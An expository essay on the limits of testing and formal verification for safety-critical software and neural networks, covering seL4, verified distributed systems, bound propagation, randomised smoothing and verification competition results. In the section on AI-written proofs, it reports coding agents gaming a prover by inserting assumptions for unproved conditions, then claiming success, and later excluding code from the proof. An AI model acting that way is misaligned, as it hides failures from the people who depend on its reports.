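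The analyst starts 90% sure that the car is safe enough, which is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Testing only has to raise the odds by a factor of 19/9, which takes 69 million failure-free miles, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require. An analyst who starts 10% sure has to raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, an analyst who starts 90% sure that the rate is a hundred times lower still needs about 86,000 years of failure-free operation.

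The starting belief needs its own support, and a good track record provides less support than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts its chance of succeeding in the next at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%.

The much larger gain that redundancy seems to offer depends on programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli show that independence is as hard to test as the original claim. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the majority decides, independent failures would defeat the system on only about three in 10¹² inputs. But two programs might fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would imply, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli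 cite, failures coincided among 27 versions of a program far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separate teams can't prevent this, because some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is more likely to defeat every version.

### Testing in service

Staged deployment means releasing a few machines, watching them, and releasing more if they perform well. In practice, it has extended what testing can establish further than any other method. When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Ten years later, Waymo's total is about 200 times larger.

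However, this evidence accumulates only while people are exposed to the risk. After t hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/t per hour, which still allows an average of three failures in the next t hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion should give even odds that the first failure will occur within the next t hours. Introducing a system in small stages limits the harm a hidden fault can do before anyone notices it, but cannot provide enough evidence to demonstrate the aviation target. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flies only about 100 million hours in 30 years, so even a perfect record would show only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is thirty times the target.

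For more common failures, the same method works well. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have 58, a reduction of 95%. The company chose the comparison itself, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, that also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles. Clubic adds that Waymo has still driven too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

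Real use also uncovers conditions that nobody thought to include in a model. CBS News lists cases of Waymo taxis driving into flooded streets, passing school buses with their stop arms out and shutting down during a power cut. A proof about the driving software would have covered a flooded street only if its author had thought of floods. A short braking test on a hosed-down road would also have exposed the false braking figure in the emergency-braking example, which no proof could do.

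The evidence has to fit the claim. Counting injuries can measure how often they happen in city traffic, but showing that no input in a given region makes the network fail requires a proof. For a whole system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, neither counting nor proof is enough by itself. Littlewood and Strigini did not expect proof to provide the missing assurance soon. In 1993 they thought it might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem that qualified.

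## Why program verification does not carry over directly

Since Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, engineers have proved a C compiler and the core of an operating system correct. A trained network is also a program, and in some ways it is simpler because it does only arithmetic and usually has no loops. But proofs of ordinary programs depend on an exact statement of what the code must do and on a structure that its programmers chose and can explain, and networks often lack these.

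### How to prove a program correct

Suppose a robot's laser scanner returns a list d of n distances, numbered d[0] to d[n − 1], and a short program finds the smallest:

```
m = d[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if d[i] < m:
        m = d[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The precondition is that the list has at least one entry. The postcondition is that m is one of the entries and that no entry is smaller than m. A proof has to cover lists of every length, so it cannot simply follow the loop from pass to pass. Instead it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The invariant here is that i is at most n and m is the smallest of the first i entries. The proof takes three steps:

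1. The invariant is true at the start. At that point i = 1 and m = d[0], which is the smallest of the first one entries, and the precondition ensures that n is at least 1.
2. Each pass preserves it. If m is the smallest of the first i entries, the pass compares it with the next entry, keeps the smaller of the two and adds 1 to i. So m is again the smallest of the first i entries, and i is still at most n because the loop only runs when i is less than n.
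3. It implies the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i is also at most n, it equals n, and m is the smallest of all the entries.

The loop does stop, because n − i falls by 1 on every pass and cannot fall below 0.

The postcondition needs both halves. If it required only that no entry is smaller than m, the one-line program m = 0 would satisfy it for every list of distances. A verifier would correctly accept that program, but a robot using it would never move.

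For larger programs, engineers prove the parts separately and then combine the proofs. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on medical software, describes the usual tool, a contract that states what a unit of code requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. Suppose the robot's controller brakes when the smallest distance is 1.5 metres or less. When engineers prove the controller correct, they can rely on the contract of the program above without examining its loop. They only have to show that the controller never passes an empty list. Together, the two proofs establish that the software issues a brake command whenever any entry is 1.5 metres or less. If a programmer later writes a faster loop, only the proof that the loop meets its contract has to change.

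The specifications for a program's parts must be compatible, and a computer can check that they are. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system. If two parts of xv6 rely on conflicting specifications, the proof checker rejects the theorem about the whole system.

### What the largest proofs assume

Program verification is a mature technology. Malhotra and colleagues, some of whom work for a verification company, cite Line 14 of the Paris Métro, where proof entirely replaced unit testing and the developers report no faults since the line opened in 1998. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* reports on a 2026 competition that tested 61 automatic verifiers on 36,402 problems about C programs.

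The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Its developers proved that its C code meets an abstract specification. According to seL4's summary of the proofs, this also rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks. The project publishes the conditions on which the proof depends in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

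| Assumption | Detail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | This happens in the assembly code |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct initial state | About 1,200 lines |
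| Memory behaves normally while the kernel itself runs | The developers proved conditions for this, but nothing forces their list of conditions to be complete |
| Devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel | Their drivers need verification of their own |
| The hardware model contains every channel through which secrets could leak | Needed only for the confidentiality proof, and known to be false for timing |
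| The logic is consistent, and the prover checked the proof correctly | The developers consider a failure here very unlikely |

This list is unusually good because most entries name something specific that an engineer can inspect, and one identifies a false assumption and the conclusion it weakens. The original article, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors the developers no longer need that assumption because an automatic tool now proves that the compiled code matches the C code.

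CompCert, a C compiler, removes the same assumption in another way, with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. Even so, researchers who tested 11 compilers found 11 bugs in CompCert, out of more than 325 in total.

That count comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, who looked for similar failures elsewhere. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

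- 11 were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- 3 were in the verification tools. (The paper's section on tools announces four but describes three, and only three fits the total.)
- 2 were in specifications.

Most of the shim bugs violated an assumption of the proof. For example, Verdi's server relied on the operating system to deliver each client request in one piece, and it could crash when only part of a request arrived. One crash even occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. The proof did not account for the program's memory use, and a backlog of more than 500,000 requests exhausted the available memory.

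The tool bugs were fewer but more alarming. When IronFleet's prover crashed, the build tool failed to detect the error message and reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that filters out duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

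In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Four comparable systems without proofs had 555 reported bugs, 12 of them in protocols. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are mature products with far more features. Still, the proofs seem to have removed errors from the part they covered. Most of the remaining bugs were in a few hundred lines at the boundary of the verified code, where it relied on assumptions about the real machine. So even for ordinary software, a proof requires trusting its assumptions instead of the code.

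A network needs all of these assumptions as well. The argument that it also resists the method itself has four premises:

1. Nobody has a specification of "pedestrian" that is independent of examples.
2. Proofs follow a structure that people gave the program, and learned weights lack one.
3. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a property is NP-complete, and a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases.
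4. Retraining changes every weight and so voids the proof.

### A specification for "pedestrian"

A verifier cannot use the postcondition that a pedestrian detector outputs "pedestrian" exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, because "the image shows a pedestrian" is not a condition on pixel values. Making it one would require a rule that decides whether any possible array of pixels shows a pedestrian. Such a rule would itself be a pedestrian detector, and if engineers could write one they trusted, they would have little need for the network. The labels in a dataset define the right answer only for the images in that dataset. Defining the right answer as "the answer most people would give" covers every image, but the only way to check the detector against that definition is to ask people about particular images, which is testing rather than proof.

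The program that finds the smallest distance is much easier to specify. Someone who has never seen the code can write its postcondition, which is shorter than the code.

Some networks are in that position too. The aircraft networks in *Reluplex* take physical quantities as inputs, so Katz and colleagues could state rules about them without referring to training examples. For instance, they proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when it is close and on a collision course. The rules leave open which advice is best between these clear cases, but they are real specifications, so the first premise is false for small control networks like these.

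Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest a way to limit the problem for perception. Safety requirements such as avoiding collisions refer to objects and their positions, not to pixels, so they propose that perception networks produce an explicit description of the scene, with a stated uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. Engineers can then specify and verify the software that uses the description. The step from the image to the description still has no specification, and Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors will carry over into the description.

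I think the first premise still holds for perception, despite the objection. Engineers can specify weaker properties, such as that a detector must give the same answer when an image is made slightly brighter, but a detector can satisfy that and still be wrong about both images.

### Structure that a proof can follow

The invariant in the distance program was easy to find because the programmer gave the variable m a specific purpose, whereas nobody assigns purposes to the units of a network during training. According to *Reluplex*, humans cannot understand large networks because of their structure, so reasoning about them by hand is impossible.

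However, an automatic verifier does not need a description of what each unit does. The proof that the tent-shaped network never exceeds 0.5 used only the signs of the numbers in two cases. Katz and colleagues' verifier works similarly, and it proved properties of 300-unit networks that no person understands in detail.

A network that runs once needs no loop invariant. It has a finite number of cases, so a complete verifier will eventually finish, whereas no algorithm can settle every question about programs with loops. This advantage disappears when a network repeatedly receives its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that such a network can carry out any computation a computer can, even if it is only four units wide, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

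Proof is still possible without human-made structure, but the verifier loses the shortcuts that a programmer's explanation provides. Unless researchers can find some structure inside the trained network, the verifier has to work through cases.

### Counting the cases

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when it outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard algorithms can check quickly. The difficulty is that there can be too many activation patterns, or combinations of active and inactive units, to check one by one. The tent-shaped network has two units, so it has at most 2² = 4 patterns, and only two of them occur for x between 0 and 1. An aircraft network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

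A cleverer method might avoid most of them, but the NP-completeness result implies that no method is likely to do so for every network. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called satisfiability, consists of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with the three parts p, q and r becomes

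1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

A clause equals 1 if at least one of its three parts is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A network can compute every clause and add up the results. Its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks could also solve all such puzzles quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

There is a catch, because a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Take an impossible puzzle that requires both X and not X, each written three times to fill a clause. At x = ½ both clauses equal 1 − max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 1, and the network appears to have solved it. Katz and colleagues had added a component to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it did not work. They replaced it with

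z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, and required z to be 0. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is no harder than NP. The theorem survived, and they extended it to networks with just one layer. On the other hand, they showed that the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

The NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers believe is false, some true properties of networks have no short proof.

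But these results concern the worst case, and networks built to encode logic puzzles may differ greatly from networks trained to steer aircraft. Katz and colleagues could ignore many of the ReLU units in their experiments, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the number of patterns is typically far below the theoretical maximum before and throughout training.

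*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over random noise in the weights for every starting network. This holds even when the original weights lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/2048. The difficulty is therefore not limited to finely balanced networks that a little noise would make easy to verify. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard, so whether they are remains an empirical question. Incomplete verifiers can also avoid much of the case-by-case search.

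Programs with loops are even harder to verify in theory than networks, so worst-case hardness cannot fully explain the difference between the two. Engineers regularly verify such programs because programmers write code they can explain, and the explanation often supplies the invariant. Networks usually have no explanation that would reduce the number of cases to check, which is why that number matters so much.

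### Proofs after retraining

When a programmer changes one function, the rest of the proof still holds as long as the function meets its contract. A training step, however, can change all of a network's weights at once, so an engineer normally cannot identify a part that has stayed the same.

This is the weakest of the four premises. If a verifier found the first proof automatically, engineers can run it again on the new weights with the same specification, which mostly takes computing time. They may not have to repeat all the work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* reuses the verifier's division of the original problem into cases, which helps when the new network is similar to the old one. The new proof may fail, but the engineers then learn something about the new network before releasing it.

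In ordinary software, too, contracts do not always prevent a change in one part from affecting others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents working on large verified programs often rewrote one part in a way that broke proofs elsewhere.

### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software was the labour of writing proofs, which AI has reduced very quickly. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* tested whether language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, whose verifier finds much of the proof itself, but only 26.8% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof.

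By July 2026, a general coding agent had proved all 4,257 lemmas at the core of Iris, a framework for proving things about programs whose parts run at the same time, without help from an expert (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*). The agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and could retry each proof up to thirty times after seeing the checker's error message. Earlier AI systems had proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems in easier collections. People had already written the statements of the lemmas, so the agent had to find only the proofs.

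Agents now also write the programs. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a JavaScript engine for which agents using Claude Opus 5.5, guided by one researcher, wrote all the code, mathematical models and proofs. The agents produced the proof of memory safety for one type of processor in a single four-week session. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel agents moved CompCert, which took about 20 years to develop, to Lean in six weeks. Moving it was easier than creating it because the agents had a finished design and proof to follow.

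In *Vero*, the best agent completed both code and proofs for 27 of 43 multi-part projects. Every agent failed on 10 projects, most of which involved properties that connect many parts of a program.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives an idea of the effort involved. Agents wrote a collection of security software, and a prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, most of them about the agents' code. For one encryption method, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of a junior developer's work, a factor of 40. Philipp also gives a more cautious factor of 20 and calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on a single case. For much of the software, the proofs covered only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside a list, and did not show that the code computed the right result.

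Several defects remained after these proofs. In a program for secure remote connections, the agent put two ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order, and the mistake was discovered only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with existing software. In another program, a routine was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption method.

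The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some conditions, it inserted a command that makes the prover assume them, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, agents excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. A strict checker can reject such tricks, as Kan and colleagues' checker did, but no checker can determine whether a specification expresses what people wanted.

AI can help find some errors in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method can detect specifications that contradict themselves, but not those that are consistent and wrong.

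The effect on the four premises is uneven. When proofs take little effort to produce, retraining is less of a problem, and an AI may find useful patterns in a network where people see none. AI cannot find a short proof where none exists, but length matters less than it used to. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and that the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it within a day.

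"Pedestrian" has no agreed formal definition, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement fits on one line and has been agreed on by mathematicians since the nineteenth century. An AI could propose a definition, but engineers would have nothing independent to compare it with. Ordinary software has the same problem. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes new companies that want to use AI to verify the world's software, including one co-founded by Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*. Metz points out that somebody must first write formal specifications of how each application should behave.

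### Replacing the network with a program

If AI can write verified programs, engineers might not need to verify the network. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, with a proof that the program meets requirements set by people. The proof does not involve the network, so the program can differ from the network on some inputs as long as it meets the requirements.

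This would remove much of the difficulty. An AI can write the program in parts with contracts, choose a structure that suits the proof, and later change one part without touching the others. The *SafeJIT* agents' instructions similarly allowed them to change how the engine was built to make it provable. Replacement looks realistic for a small controller with a clear specification, and recent results make it more realistic than it was in 2023.

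Replacing a pedestrian detector with a verified program faces two further obstacles. First, it is unclear whether a much simpler program can do the job. Engineers adopted networks for vision because they outperformed hand-written rules, and a program that reproduced millions of learned weights as constants would be as hard to analyse as the network. Second, the requirement is hard to define. The verified programs of 2026 satisfy properties that people could define in advance, such as memory safety or agreement with the rules of the C language. A replacement detector could be proved to have all of those properties and still fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

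## Proving a property of the network itself

Engineers who keep the neural network can still prove a property of it if they can write that property as a condition on numbers. Nobody can write "the detector recognises every pedestrian" this way, but "the detector's output stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount" is easy to write. Verifiers now prove this kind of stability for networks with millions of weights, although the property is weaker than it sounds.

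### Input regions and output conditions

If f is the function that a network computes, a property with input region X and output condition ψ has the form

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers in practice search for a counterexample to the property and prove the property by showing that none exists.

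When the inputs are physical quantities, the region can be large and easy to interpret. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. One property to check is that the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges.

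When the input is a camera image, researchers choose one image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, as class c, and use all the images close to it as the region. This gives the formula for local robustness:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class j other than c: f_c(x) > f_j(x)

Here f_c(x) is the network's score for class c, and ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually record brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 means every pixel can become up to 8 steps lighter or darker. Some proofs instead use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

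Local robustness depends on what the picture shows only through the label c, which a person gave to x₀. A network that classifies every image as "pedestrian" is locally robust around every picture of a pedestrian.

### Bound propagation by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The claim is that y is never negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. A verifier can start by tracking only ranges, as with the tent-shaped network, a method called interval bound propagation:

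1. x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so the first unit's output does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the second unit's output lies in [0, 1].
3. y therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

This is sound, but it does not prove the claim. An output of −1 is impossible because x₁ would have to be both 0 and 1.

The error from interval bounds grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use interval bounds at some points inside a network to split the work between two graphics processors (GPUs). The final bounds differed from those of a tighter method by about 2 to 6 in four-layer networks, and by at least 750 in one six-layer network.

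The tighter method is linear relaxation. Instead of a range for each unit, the verifier keeps a straight-line upper and lower bound in terms of the original inputs, so it does not forget that two units depend on the same x₁. If a unit's input t can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λt ≤ max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the second unit, l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The first unit's input is never negative, so its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. Together these give

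y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. That is better than −1, but still not enough.

The verifier now splits the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0, 2].
- Otherwise the second unit outputs x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which also lies in [0, 2].

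The claim holds in both cases, so it holds everywhere. The split works because it replaces a loose straight-line bound with an exact formula. Intervals alone would still give −1 in the second case, since they would again treat the two units as independent.

### Branch-and-bound

Verifiers apply the same steps to large networks in a procedure called branch-and-bound. They compute bounds for the whole region and stop if these settle the claim. If not, they split the region or treat the active and inactive states of one ReLU unit as separate cases. They then compute new bounds for each part and continue until they prove every part, find a counterexample or run out of time. Splitting the region works well when the network has only a few inputs, but splitting on units is usually better for images, which have thousands.

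Only units that could be either active or inactive over the region need a case split. In the example, that was one of the two units. A smaller region leaves fewer such units, so a proof is often much easier for a small ε than for a large one.

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after two refinements. The α stands for the slopes called λ above, which the program adjusts to make the bounds as tight as possible. The β is a multiplier that lets the program use the condition defining a case. Suppose it must show that x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 in the case where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Over the whole square of inputs, the minimum of x₂ − x₁ is −1, which is too low to prove this. But for any β ≥ 0, adding β(x₁ − x₂) cannot raise the expression within this case, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on x₂ − x₁ there. With β = 1 the sum is 0 everywhere, so x₂ − x₁ is at least 0 in this case. A GPU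 can process thousands of such cases at once.

The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. Relusplitter, a set of competition problems, uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow every operation inside the network, whereas randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and so works at any size. However, smoothing changes the classifier and proves a slightly different property. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard theorem.

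The method adds random noise to every pixel of an image, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network answers A on at least a fraction pA of all possible noisy copies, and any other class on at most a fraction pB. The most common answer then stays A for every image within Euclidean distance

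R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33.

The formula comes from the worst possible case. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Class A loses the most copies if the network answers A everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. Then Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by r/σ. For the strongest rival, Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by at most r/σ. Class A stays ahead as long as

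Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ

and solving for r gives the radius R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. On a colour image with 150,528 pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach that distance by changing every value by 0.003, which is less than one brightness step. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 would also stay within the radius.

The theorem is exact, but computing pA exactly would require running the network on every possible noisy copy. Instead, pA has to be estimated from samples, so each certificate holds only with a stated confidence. By the 3/n rule, if the network answers A on 300 noisy copies in a row, pA is at least about 0.99 at 95% confidence, and pB is at most the remaining 0.01. About 690 such copies would raise the confidence in these bounds to 99.9%. The main doubts about road tests don't apply to these samples, because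 a computer draws them independently from exactly the distribution in the theorem.

Increasing the number of agreeing copies from 300 to 300,000 would increase the radius only from 1.16 to about 2.13. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so a system that relies on it has to run the network many times on every image. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) classes the method among verifiers with probabilistic guarantees.

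### The verification competitions

VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, is the best measure of progress, because the organisers run all the tools themselves on machines of equal cost. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

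The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters (weights and biases), and the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, had 138 million. Most were ReLU networks, many of them convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over an image. A few were small vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models.

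Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of July 2026, when 13 tools took part. There were 6 extended benchmarks and 24 regular ones, with 3,373 problems in the regular track. The leading tools in that track were:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Place in 2025 |
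|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | new |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 | 4 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. Vibecheck's developers used the agent to build it in two months, and it gave no wrong answers in the competition.

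α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular problems, but almost a third of them concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 100 classes, it solved 160 of 200 problems. It also solved all 186 problems about the aircraft networks from *Reluplex*, with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original verification times ranged from seconds to days.

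The largest network with proofs was VGG-16. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. But it proved only 123 of 200 properties of vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters, about 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16 has, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer benchmark, had removed the problems that a simple method could prove.

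Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it, because the organisers normally catch a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had excluded nearly all images for which an attack could find one. On a different benchmark, ACT lost points on seven of the eight false properties.

The penalty for wrong answers is severe for a contest but mild for a safety argument, because a tool that guesses loses no points overall if 15 of every 16 guesses are right. SobolBox comes close to guessing. It samples a network's outputs and can report that a property holds if the sampled range looks safe. On one benchmark, it answered all 21 problems and got two wrong. Wrong answers include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A bug that produced invalid counterexamples contributed to the last-placed tool's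 955 wrong answers.

Benchmarks with known answers are a better check on soundness. One of them, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where standard attacks would miss them, and α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer was on this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually supply a certificate with each proof, so that a separate program can check it. A safety argument would then no longer depend on tens of thousands of lines of verifier code being free of bugs.

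### How many images have a proof

The 2026 report also describes six networks that researchers had trained to be provably robust. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
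|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of the unaltered pictures. Training a network to withstand larger changes has greatly reduced its ordinary accuracy, and I would not want such a network to detect pedestrians, even if it came with many robustness certificates.

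Verification time also affects certified accuracy. The wide network in the second row is the more accurate of the two at 2/255, but it has a lower certified accuracy. If all its undecided cases turned out to be robust, its certified accuracy would rise to 74.61%, higher than the other network could reach, so it is unknown which network is more robust.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. They reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks by storing half of the weights on each of two GPUs and assembling each layer only when needed. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical. During branch-and-bound, however, the adjustable slopes use most of the memory, and this method does not split them between the GPUs.

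### Language models

Nobody has published a comparable robustness proof for a large language model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the main verification methods still apply only to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to a proof, using GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The method tests whether the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. It certified 40% of cases at one setting. But its bounds were sometimes wrong until the researchers multiplied them by a safety factor of 2, which they checked against sampling and attacks. This is good evidence of stability but not a proof, because the factor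 might be too small for a case they did not try.

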